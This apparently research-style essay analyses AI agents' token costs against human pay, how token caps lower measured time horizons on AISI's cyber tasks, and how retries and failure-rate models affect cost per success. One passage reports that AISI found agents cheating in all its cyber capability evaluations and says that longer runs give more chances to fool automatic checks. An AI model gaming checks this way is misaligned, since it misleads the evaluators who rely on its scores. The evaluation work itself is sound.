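A low average also doesn't show that the ratio stays flat as tasks get longer. The average pools successful runs on tasks of all lengths, and successes were much more common on short tasks. OpenAI's o1 averaged 100% success on tasks that take people up to 30 seconds and 7% on eight-hour research-engineering tasks. Even if the few successes on long tasks were expensive, they would hardly change the pooled figure.

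In the interview with Rein, Filan worried that if a one-minute task cost $1, a two-minute task $2 and a four-minute task $4, a model might be able to do a month of human work but cost more than the human. But at those prices, the agent costs $60 per hour of human work whatever the task's length, or about $10,000 for a month of 167 working hours. An employer who pays people more than $60 an hour would save money on both the one-minute task and the month-long one.

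Rein roughly estimated that agents were at least ten times cheaper than people on the longer tasks, though he said he wished he knew the exact costs. His estimate seems plausible. At the $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues assumed, a person costs $1,149 for an eight-hour task. An agent that uses its full 8 million tokens is at least ten times cheaper if they cost less than about $14 per million on average. For a two-hour task, the threshold is about $3.60. The 50-step run in the first section averaged $0.70 per million tokens with caching and $3.24 without, both below the two-hour threshold.

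A fixed token limit also restricts how much of the trend can come from spending. If the limit stays at 8 million tokens while the horizon doubles, the maximum number of tokens per hour of human work, for tasks at the horizon, falls by half. A newer agent could still use more tokens than its predecessor if the predecessor stopped well short of the limit, and each token could cost more. When horizons were around two hours, Rein thought that better use of extra computation would eventually make very long tasks expensive.

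### How tokens grow with task length

The most useful evidence on longer tasks comes from *More compute, more capability* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). For each task, it plots the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it against human completion time, covering 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks. The software results cover 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and the cybersecurity results cover 11 released between April 2025 and April 2026.

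The researchers found a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If the exponent describes tokens as a function of human time, then

tokens = k · t^a

where t is the human time, k is a constant and a is the exponent. Human pay grows in proportion to t, so at a fixed token price the cost ratio grows in proportion to t^(a − 1). With an exponent of 1 it is the same at every length. Below 1 it falls as tasks get longer, and above 1 it rises. The table compares a 40-hour task with a one-hour task.

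| Exponent | Tokens for the whole task | Tokens and cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 13 times as many | One third |
| 1.0 | 40 times as many | Unchanged |
| 1.7 | About 530 times as many | 13 times as high |

AISI's fitted range therefore supports Greenblatt's argument. Agents use more tokens on longer tasks, but no more, and perhaps fewer, per hour that the task would take a person. Even the successful runs that used the fewest tokens follow this pattern, so AISI suggests that the work itself requires a minimum number of tokens and that waste alone doesn't explain the growth.

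Greenblatt argues that such a minimum might exist in software because an agent at least has to write the finished code. A mathematics problem with a numerical answer has no comparable minimum, since a good enough model could in principle answer it in a single token. So the relationship could differ between fields or change as models improve. AISI has tested it only in software and cybersecurity, and reports considerable scatter around the trend.

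### An illustration that doesn't fit the exponent

AISI illustrates the power law by saying that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human one minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. Taken literally, these figures imply much faster growth than the fitted exponent does. An hour-long task is 60 times as long as a one-minute task and uses 1,000 times as many tokens, which gives an exponent of log 1,000 / log 60, or about 1.7. Between an hour and a 40-hour week, the exponent is about 1.9.

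Loose rounding can't easily explain the gap. A working week is 2,400 minutes, so if token use grows in proportion to task length (an exponent of 1) and a week-long task needs a billion tokens, a one-minute task needs about 417,000, which few people would describe as "thousands".

The fit may instead give human time as a function of tokens. With an exponent of 0.7, tokens would then grow as human time to the power of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If a one-minute task takes 10,000 tokens, a one-hour task would take about 3.5 million and a task lasting a working week about 670 million, which is much closer to the illustration. This would also reverse the conclusion, because agents would use more tokens per hour of human time on longer tasks. But AISI's main text describes the tokens needed as proportional to human time, which favours the first reading.

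AISI's other examples don't establish whether longer tasks need more tokens per human hour. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated cyberattack, takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. That is 1.5 million tokens per human hour, about what AISI's figure for an hour-long task would suggest if token use grew in proportion to task length. On Epoch AI's MirrorCode, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. If the work took three 40-hour weeks, that would be about 8 million tokens per human hour. The first figure is a minimum for success and the second is the most that a model used, so the difference between them doesn't show that tokens per human hour rise with task length.

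AISI marked both the exponent and the illustration as forthcoming work. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, appears to be the promised paper, but its abstract gives no exponent relating tokens to human time. The discrepancy therefore remains unresolved, and it greatly affects the estimated cost of week-long tasks. If a one-hour task costs 1% of the human's pay, a 40-hour task costs 1% with an exponent of 1 and about 13% with an exponent of 1.7. If the one-hour task costs 10%, the 40-hour task costs about 130% with an exponent of 1.7.

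### What the favourable figures leave out

The figure from Kwa and colleagues leaves out failed runs, which matter more as tasks get longer. If every attempt costs 10% of the human's pay, each success costs about 11% when nine attempts in ten succeed, and 100% when only one in ten does. A single agent's cost per success, relative to human pay, can therefore rise steeply with task length even if its successful runs cost a constant share of that pay. The effect on the trend between models is smaller. If each model is compared at its own 50% horizon and failures cost as much as successes, including failures doubles every model's cost per success and leaves the trend unchanged.

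But failed runs can use more tokens than successful ones. If a successful run takes 1 million tokens and a failed one continues to an 8-million-token limit, each success at a 50% success rate takes an average of 9 million tokens, including those used in failed runs. Kwa and colleagues found that 16 of 32 sampled o1 failures occurred because the agent gave up too soon, so many of that model's failures may have used few tokens. Newer agents that persist for longer could use more tokens when they fail.

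In the same study, only 286 of 558 human attempts on the longer sets of tasks succeeded, and the calculation of human cost leaves out the other 272. The team thinks many of those failures had to do with its payment scheme, which encouraged people to guess or give up early. Even so, a comparison that includes the cost of agents' failed attempts should also include the cost of people's.

The cost of checking results might favour agents on longer tasks. When Kwa and colleagues had solutions to issues from METR's repository graded by hand, easier issues were generally quicker to grade, and every issue took less time to grade than to solve. If checking time grows more slowly than working time, it makes up a smaller share of the cost of a long task. The team planned a cost measure combining grading effort, model cost and success rate.

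AISI's use of the cheapest successful run is also a problem because an employer has to choose an agent before knowing which run will be cheapest. Jorgensen and colleagues found that the tokens needed for success on a given task vary within a fairly narrow range on a logarithmic scale, which suggests that an agent's cheapest success may cost about as much as its typical one. But AISI took the minimum across many agents, and the differences between agents could be much larger.

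The fitted exponent could be too high or too low. Agents solve short tasks many times, which gives them more chances of a success that uses unusually few tokens, while a long task may have only one or two successes. This would make token use appear to grow faster with task length than it does. On the other hand, the chart omits tasks that no agent solved within its limit, and these probably include the ones that need the most tokens. Their absence would tend to flatten the fitted line, as would errors in the human completion times.

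The tasks are tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear feedback or a changing environment, and they averaged 3.2. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. After allowing for length, success rates fell by about 8 percentage points for each extra point of messiness. Agents also wasted tokens when they had to find things out for themselves. In one task they tried one text encoding after another instead of running a simple command that would have identified the file type. If real projects involve more of this, their costs could grow faster with length than they did on AISI's tasks.

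List prices also add uncertainty, because a provider may charge much more than a model costs to run, or less to win customers. An employer deciding today only needs the price, but a forecast also has to consider whether the price can last. AISI avoids this problem by counting tokens, but token counts alone can't show that the cost ratio is flat. If a small model solves the one-minute tasks and only a large one solves the week-long tasks, the large model's tokens may cost several times as much, which would raise the cost ratio even with an exponent of exactly 1.

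## The case that spending limits hide capability and slow the measured trend

If agents need more tokens for longer tasks, a token limit that is the same for every task cuts off the longest tasks first. An agent gets a full attempt at every ten-minute task but may fail a ten-hour one only because it ran out of tokens. AISI argues that such limits make current models look less capable than they are, and that the gap widens with each generation. If so, time-horizon charts made under a fixed limit also understate the pace of progress.

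Suppose a model needs a million tokens for every hour a task takes a human. Without a limit, four successive models could complete tasks of up to 30 minutes, 2 hours, 8 hours and 32 hours. Under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the first two models' horizons would be measured correctly, but the third and fourth would each measure 2.5 hours. An evaluator would conclude that progress had nearly ended with the second model. A cap of 50 million tokens would show all four horizons correctly. Real caps have a less abrupt effect because some long tasks take few tokens, but they can still lower the measured horizons of new models more than those of old ones.

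A higher token cap steepens the trend only if newer models gain more from the extra tokens than older ones do. If it lengthened every model's horizon sevenfold, the whole line would move up and its slope would stay the same.

### Capability as a curve over spending

AISI treats capability as a curve over spending, so a score taken while the curve is still rising is only a lower bound on capability. Noam Brown, who helped build OpenAI's first reasoning models, makes the same case for AI benchmarks in general in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk for the machine-learning conference ICML. He argues that single scores hide trends in both capability and safety. He wants evaluators to plot performance against computation, and companies to update their preparedness frameworks, which set out the capabilities that call for extra safeguards, to account for realistic heavy use.

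AISI and Brown don't start from wages because they are concerned with safety. An attacker may spend far more on one target than an evaluator spends on a test task, and may not care whether a person would be cheaper. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could change the outcome of a risk assessment. To avoid stopping tests too early, AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more tokens still let a model complete harder tasks.

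### The March 2026 study

The first evidence came from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports tests that AISI ran alongside the AI security company Irregular in early 2026. Each compared models from November 2025 with earlier ones on part of its own private set of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed the record of earlier steps so agents could keep working beyond the model's normal text limit.

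Success rates rose with the budget for both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. The two organisations concluded that recent models can productively use 10 to 50 times the token budgets that evaluators typically allow. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. According to AISI, extra budget had rarely changed results previously, because many models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues similarly found that most models from 2024 and early 2025 levelled off well below METR's limits.

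In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each equal gain took more tokens than the last. If going from 1 million to 2 million tokens adds five points, the next five points take another 2 million tokens and the five after that take another 4 million.

Irregular therefore proposes tracking cost per success, including the cost of failed attempts. This cost is high at a very low budget because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. Both organisations found this pattern on their difficult tasks.

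An employer who wants the lowest cost per success might set a budget well below the one that gives the longest time horizon. In AISI's example of a 5% and a 30% success rate, if every run used its whole budget, each success would take an average of 40 million tokens at the lower limit of 2 million and 167 million at the higher limit. But restarting after 2 million tokens helps only on tasks the agent can sometimes finish within that limit, so it wouldn't solve a task that needs 10 million.

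### Refitting the horizons

AISI had already been estimating time horizons for cyber tasks under a much tighter limit. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports 80% horizons with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. The tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering and breaking into websites. AISI timed experts on over a third of them and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It says the token cap understates what frontier models can do but keeps the results comparable over time.

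Under that cap, AISI estimated in November 2025 that horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a lasting acceleration.

In July, AISI re-estimated the horizons with token budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million. With the larger budget, the 80% horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and another recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

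Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar effect on a different set of 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. Because this compares one model under two budgets, it supports AISI's claim that spending limits lower measured horizons, but not the claim that they slow the trend.

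### How the fit treats runs that hit the cap

AISI says it fits its curves to "token-censored success rates". McFadyen and colleagues, also at AISI, give a formula for reading success at a lower limit off a longer run:

S(b) = s if κ ≤ b, and 0 otherwise

Here s is 1 if the run eventually succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, κ is the number of tokens the agent had used when it succeeded, and b is the token limit. Averaging S(b) over all runs gives the success rate at that limit. Suppose an agent attempts a task five times. Four attempts succeed, after 1 million, 2 million, 6 million and 30 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The success rate is 40% at a limit of 2.5 million tokens, 60% at 10 million and 80% at 50 million.

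A run that would have succeeded only after the token limit counts as a failure. This is the right way to measure what an agent can do with 2.5 million tokens, but not what it can do at all. If AISI got its low-budget results by cutting long runs short, it may also have overstated the gain from a higher cap, because a run cut short can understate what an agent would do on a small budget.

AISI then fits a logistic curve, as METR does, but adds a penalty on extreme values. An ordinary fit can break down when an agent solves nearly every task, because the results no longer show where its success rate starts to fall. If the agent solves every task, moving the curve towards longer tasks always improves the fit slightly, so the estimated horizon grows without limit. AISI kept its 2.5-million-token cap partly to avoid this problem. The penalty keeps the estimate finite, but for the strongest models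 the estimate then depends partly on the size of the penalty.

The 14-hour horizon estimate is uncertain. It exceeds the longest task in AISI's suite, which takes 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few expert timings for them.

The 2-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with AISI's results from May. Under the 2.5-million-token cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Both models therefore seem to have 80% horizons well above two hours. The July figure may come from a trend line that the best models exceeded, or failures on shorter tasks may have pulled the estimate down. If the true horizon under the lower cap is longer than two hours, the extra tokens lengthened it less than sevenfold.

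### What a 60% steeper trend means

For models released over the past year, AISI finds that the frontier time-horizon trend is about 60% steeper with a 50-million-token limit than with a 2.5-million-token limit. On a logarithmic scale, a slope 1.6 times as steep means 1.6 times as many doublings per year. If horizons double every 80 days at the lower limit, they double every 50 days at the higher one.

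Dividing the published 4.7 months by 1.6 would be a mistake, because the 4.7 months describes progress since late 2024 and the 60% applies only to the past year's models. Even under the lower cap, those models were improving faster than the 4.7-month figure implies. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens and 40 to 50 days at 50 million. The division would give 2.9 months, or about 89 days, which is close to the slow end of the range for the lower cap.

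The two slopes also imply that extra tokens lengthen the time horizon much more than they did a year earlier. With doubling times of 80 and 50 days, the horizon doubles about 4.6 times a year at the lower limit and 7.3 times at the higher one, so the ratio between the two horizons grows by a factor of about 6.7 a year. Since the ratio is about seven now, it would have been close to one a year earlier. That estimate is probably too low, because the March study found that older models also gained from larger budgets, but the increase in the ratio fits the finding that newer models gained more.

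It is unclear how long the steeper trend can last. Part of the steepness may come from a one-off improvement, as models learned to work productively for tens of millions of tokens. A cap of 50 million tokens will also start to limit models once their horizons are long enough, and the trend measured under it will then understate their progress.

Each slope is estimated from only a few models. When AISI left out one model at a time, its 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The comparison between caps covers a shorter period and uses only the frontier models within it, so a single model could affect its result more. Progress is also uneven across tasks, and newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of them, depending on the suite.

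### Tasks that don't fit under the usual caps

A 2.5-million-token cap would have hidden every success on The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps across about 20 machines. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Earlier models didn't finish, but they also got further in AISI's tests as their budgets grew.

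Budgets are much larger on MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR. Agents try to rebuild each of its 25 programs without seeing the source code. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that rebuilding the hardest would take an engineer weeks to months without AI. Most attempts in the original study had a budget of 1 billion tokens, and the current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days.

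According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page, many software benchmarks limit spending to around $1 to $10, even for tasks that would take a person weeks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 spent $251 and 14 hours recreating gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that this would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests. A $10 limit would have ended the attempt after 4% of the $251 had been spent.

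These results show that some long tasks need large budgets, but not how the budget changes the trend. Measuring that would require testing successive models under several limits. Models have also probably seen the original programs in training. Epoch AI doubts that memorisation explains most of the results, because agents recreated several programs that showed no signs of it and failed on some that did, but it can't rule out some effect.

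### Whether the hidden capability is affordable

Raising the token cap 20-fold lengthened the frontier time horizon in AISI's tests about sevenfold, so the cap per hour of human work rose by a factor of 20/7, or about 2.9. The table shows the same calculation for the other horizons and also includes Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AISI tested only under the lower cap in its May results.

| Model | Success rate | Token cap | Horizon | Cap per human hour |
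|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 2.5 million | 16 minutes | 9.4 million |
| Another recent model | 80% | 2.5 million | 40 minutes | 3.8 million |
| Another recent model | 80% | 50 million | 4 hours | 12.5 million |
| AISI's frontier | 80% | 2.5 million | 2 hours | 1.3 million |
| AISI's frontier | 80% | 50 million | 14 hours | 3.6 million |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (Lyptus) | 50% | 2 million | 3.1 hours | 0.6 million |
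| GPT-5.3 Codex (Lyptus) | 50% | 10 million | 10.5 hours | 1.0 million |

For each model or frontier tested at two limits, the larger budget gives a longer horizon but takes more tokens per human hour of work. Ord found the same pattern near the top of agents' performance curves. But newer models reach their horizons with fewer tokens per human hour. Sonnet 4.5 had about 9.4 million tokens per human hour at its horizon under the 2.5-million-token cap, while the current frontier has only 3.6 million under the 50-million-token cap. Relative to the length of the work, the higher cap is therefore tighter now than the lower one was for Sonnet 4.5. Keeping the cap at 2.5 million tokens would make it tighter still, and an employer would have no reason to insist on that.

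In AISI's March study, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. An expert paid the $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues assumed would earn about $2,011 for a 14-hour task. The average run cost 0.5% of that, or about $0.70 per hour of the task, and the most expensive cost less than 3%, or about $4.30 per hour. At an 80% success rate, paying for failed attempts adds about a quarter to the cost per success if they cost as much as successful ones.

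The average probably understates the cost of a 14-hour task, because it includes easy tasks that agents finish early. The models behind the 14-hour horizon are also newer than those in the March study and may cost more to run. Even so, 50 million tokens would have to cost about $40 per million to match the expert's pay. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, or $0.85 per million, so the price could rise more than fortyfold before the agent cost as much as the expert.

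Longer tasks look similarly cheap. The $85 run cost $4.25 for each of the 20 hours an expert would need, although neither Opus model completed the attack. If GPT-5.5's runs cost the same, its success rate of 3 in 10 would put the cost per success at $283, or about $14 per human hour. For gotree, the agent cost between $0.37 and $3.14 per human hour, based on an estimate of 2 to 17 40-hour weeks for a person to do the work. All of these are far below the $120 an hour that Ord read from METR's chart for GPT-5 on two-hour software tasks. But the types of task differ, and Ord's figure relies on METR's guess at OpenAI's costs.

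If the 14-hour estimate is right, the cost-parity horizon for AISI's tasks is at least that long, because the expert's pay would buy far more than 50 million tokens. In that case, the 2.5-million-token cap hid capability that an employer could easily have afforded. The size of the increase in hourly cost is less certain, because the factor of 2.9 compares limits, and agents often stop before reaching them. At $0.85 per million tokens, an average $10 run would have used about 12 million tokens, roughly a quarter of the 50-million-token cap.

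### Why cyber tasks may gain more than other work

AISI's refit covers only cyber tasks, which are well suited to long runs. In AISI's capture-the-flag exercises, an agent must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Software checks each attempt and the agent learns the result, so it can keep trying without the risk of handing over a wrong answer. AISI thinks extra tokens may help less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. In March it also noted that METR's results suggest the gains at high budgets may not extend to all software tasks.

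Automatic checking also keeps the cost down. An hour of expert checking per result would alone cost about $144, more than twice as much as AISI's most expensive run. But automatic checks can be fooled. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A longer run gives an agent more chances to find a way to cheat, so any cheating that reviewers miss could inflate horizons more at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

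Real attacks may also allow fewer attempts. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent can keep probing until its tokens run out. On a well-defended network, each failed attempt could reveal the attacker, so a larger token budget might help much less.

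## What more tokens, retries and parallel attempts buy

An agent can use a larger budget to work longer in a single run, submit several answers during that run, or start the task afresh in separate runs. AISI's claim that spending limits hide capability holds only if at least one of these produces more correct work. Ord worries about how much each extra success costs.

### The arithmetic of retries

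Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, it needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. If each attempt costs c, the average cost per success is c/p. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this figure, calculated separately for each problem, to compare language models with each other and with hiring an expert. If a model never solves a problem, its cost per success is infinite, so the expert is cheaper.

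Here are two agents whose attempts cost $10 each.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Success within 1 attempt | 50% | 5% |
| Success within 5 attempts | 97% | 23% |
| Success within 10 attempts | 99.9% | 40% |
| Attempts needed for a 95% chance | 5 | 59 |
| Average cost per success | $20 | $200 |

If a person would earn $100 for the task, only the first agent is worth using. In general, retrying is cheaper than hiring whenever p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is higher than the cost of that attempt divided by the person's pay.

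This assumes that whoever runs the agent can tell immediately, and for free, whether an answer is correct. If each check costs v, the cost per success becomes (c + v)/p. With $15 checks, the weaker agent's cost per success rises from $200 to $500, because 20 attempts need 20 checks. Unreliable checks are worse. If automatic tests accept every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, 95% of the stronger agent's accepted answers are correct, compared with only 51% of the weaker agent's, and more attempts don't raise that share.

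Taking a majority vote among several answers doesn't require a way to check them, but it is rarely worth the cost. Even if wrong answers never match, a vote among three raises the success rate by at most a quarter, for example from 50% to 62.5%, and triples the cost. Erol and colleagues found no economic gain from votes among three or four answers on any of their six benchmarks. Having models revise their own answers lowered the cost per success on only two of the six. These tests used models from 2024, but the limit on gains from three-answer votes applies to newer models too.

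Retries also don't help with tasks that an agent always fails. If an agent always solves half its tasks and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 50%. The formula predicts that this will rise to 99.9% after ten attempts, but it will stay at 50%. GPT-5 always failed about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon, so retries would not have raised its success rate near the horizon above about two thirds.

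In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs. Together, the two runs solved 8 different problems, fewer than the 11 or so expected if the model had the same independent chance of solving every problem.

### Longer runs, repeated answers and parallel runs

McFadyen and colleagues made the broadest comparison of more tokens, retries and parallel attempts, using 12 models and seven benchmarks. They tested six of the models on the five main benchmarks: FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects), TerminalBench (command-line work), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects) and HealthBench (medical conversations). The other two were AISI's cyber tests, for which they reused existing results.

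On the main benchmarks, each model made five runs per task with oracle feedback and five without. With feedback, the model received word after every submission on whether its answer was correct. Without it, the model received only confirmation that the software had saved its answer. In both conditions, it could keep submitting answers until it ran out of tokens or gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

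The table shows how much success rates rose when the budget increased from a typical published level to the study's much larger one. HealthBench gives partial credit, so its gain is in points on its own scale. The last column divides each gain by the number of times the budget doubled.

| Benchmark | Token limit, typical → expanded | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
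| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench's small total gain understates the benefit of more tokens, since its budget grew by only about a third. All six models were still improving at the 10-million-token limit, as were all ten models on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. More tokens barely helped on HealthBench, even with over 600 times the typical budget. The FrontierMath result is the least certain because the team used only 12 of its problems and the gains varied widely between models.

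The FrontierMath figures also allow a rough estimate of what the extra successes cost. At 10 million tokens, a single run succeeded 62.5% of the time on average, which implies about 51% at 1 million. The first million tokens of each run therefore work out to at most 2 million tokens per success. If runs stop once they succeed, the other 49% continue for up to 9 million more tokens each, which works out to at most 38 million tokens per additional success, or about 19 times as many. At the $0.85 per million tokens that AISI's figures imply for Claude Opus, 38 million tokens cost about $32, less than the expert in Kwa and colleagues' study is paid for 15 minutes. The true cost may be higher, because mathematical reasoning probably uses a larger share of expensive output tokens. The same result can therefore show both Ord's diminishing returns and AISI's affordable hidden capability.

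Submitting more than one answer helped on every benchmark. The next table shows how many points the extra answers added to the success rate and compares one long run with ten shorter runs that share the same total budget. For HealthBench, the team counted an answer as a success if it scored above the median.

| Benchmark | Resubmission, no feedback | Resubmission, oracle feedback | One long run | Ten short runs |
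|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | +8.4 | +12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where models kept improving for 12 or 13 submissions. The only other benchmark where it had a statistically significant effect on eventual success was SWE-Bench Pro. Many Humanity's Last Exam questions have short answers, so a model that learns its answer is wrong can try another. This is a realistic way to work if software can check the result, as it can with code or formal proofs, but doctors and lawyers have no such check.

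Even the gains measured without feedback are larger than a user could get, because the scoring counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, although the model didn't know which one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A small pilot suggested that another model could often pick the right answer, which would recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

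Without feedback, more than 90% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model was repeating itself, so a larger token limit wouldn't have changed those runs. On TerminalBench, about a third of runs ran out of tokens.

Parallel runs help only when a short run has a real chance of success. Ten short runs began to outperform one long run at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at or near the largest budgets on the other three benchmarks. The newest models gained least from parallel runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

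The ten-run figures again count a task as solved if any run solved it. Users therefore get HealthBench's rise from 50% to 78% only if they can pick a good answer out of the ten.

McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations on six benchmarks. They measured reach (the share of tasks that a model solved in at least two runs), reliability (how often it solved those tasks) and efficiency (how many output tokens it needed). Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks and were more reliable on five. They used fewer tokens on all except FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

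Better reliability lowers the cost per success even when token use stays the same. If a new model solves a task in three out of four runs and its predecessor solved it in one out of four, the cost per success falls by two thirds at the same cost per run. Newer models can therefore be cheaper to use despite the weak efficiency gains.

### Whether retries become unaffordable on long tasks

A single attempt is less likely to succeed on a longer task, so the cost per success depends on how quickly the success rate falls with task length. Ord (2025) proposed a model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* in which the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. The success rate is then 2^(−t/h), where t is the task's length and h, the 50% horizon, acts as a half-life. Doubling the task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a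 one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

This would happen if a long task were a chain of steps that must all succeed and agents couldn't repair earlier mistakes. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR had measured a ratio of about 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

If an attempt costs r dollars per human hour, the model gives

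cost per success = r · t · 2^(t/h)

The human costs w · t dollars, so the agent is cheaper on tasks shorter than h · log₂(w/r). This break-even length doubles if the half-life doubles, and grows by one half-life if the price of inference halves.

*Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) uses this model to estimate which tasks agents can do profitably. Her main example assumes that the agent has a half-life of 5 hours and takes 80 steps, at $0.22 each, per hour of human work, and that a human costs $150 an hour. She also allows for some human review and for steps becoming more expensive as the record of earlier work grows. The agent costs half as much as the human on an 8-hour task, 1.4 times as much on a 16-hour task and 40 times as much on a 40-hour task. An 80-hour task takes the agent 65,536 attempts on average and costs $124 million. She concludes that cheaper inference can't meaningfully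 extend the range of profitable tasks and that only longer half-lives can.

Her formulas don't fully support this. Without the extras, they give a break-even length of about 15 hours, and a 16-fold price cut would add four half-lives, raising it to about 35 hours. She also overstates the effect of a longer half-life, saying that doubling it to 10 hours moves the boundary from 12–16 hours to 40–60. With a 10-hour half-life, a 40-hour task would take 16 attempts at $950 each, or about $15,200, while the human costs $6,000. The break-even length would be about 27 hours.

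A more serious problem is Gus Hamilton's finding that the risk of failure declines during a task. He fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which in the same notation gives a success rate of 2^(−(t/h)^k). Ord's model is the case where k is 1, and a k below 1 means the risk declines. Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this and gave up the assumption of a constant rate. Stakenborg revised her calculation the day after publishing it, following a comment from Ord.

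METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. With a slope of β = 1, it gives a success rate of 1/(1 + t/h), so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The table applies all three curves to Stakenborg's example, using her cost per attempt and leaving out review.

| Task length | Constant risk | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours: attempts per success | 9.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
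| 16 hours: cost relative to human | 1.3 times | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |
| 40 hours: attempts per success | 256 | 11 | 9 |
| 40 hours: cost relative to human | 41 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 80 hours: attempts per success | 65,536 | 39 | 17 |
| 80 hours: cost relative to human | 10,400 times | 6 times | 2.7 times |

The $124 million task costs about $74,000 under the Weibull curve and $32,000 under METR's. Price cuts also have a different effect under METR's curve. With this slope, the cost per human hour grows only in proportion to 1 + t/h, so halving the price slightly more than doubles the break-even length. Whether cheaper inference can make long tasks affordable depends on success rates far beyond the 50% horizon, and Ord thinks the data can't yet show which curve is right at those lengths.

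The gentler curves may overstate how much retries help. Ord pointed out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the average success rate fall slowly even if the risk of failure is constant on each task. For example, if an agent always solves a tenth of 40-hour tasks and never solves the rest, retrying a failed task never helps, even though the average success rate of 10% would imply one success in every ten attempts.

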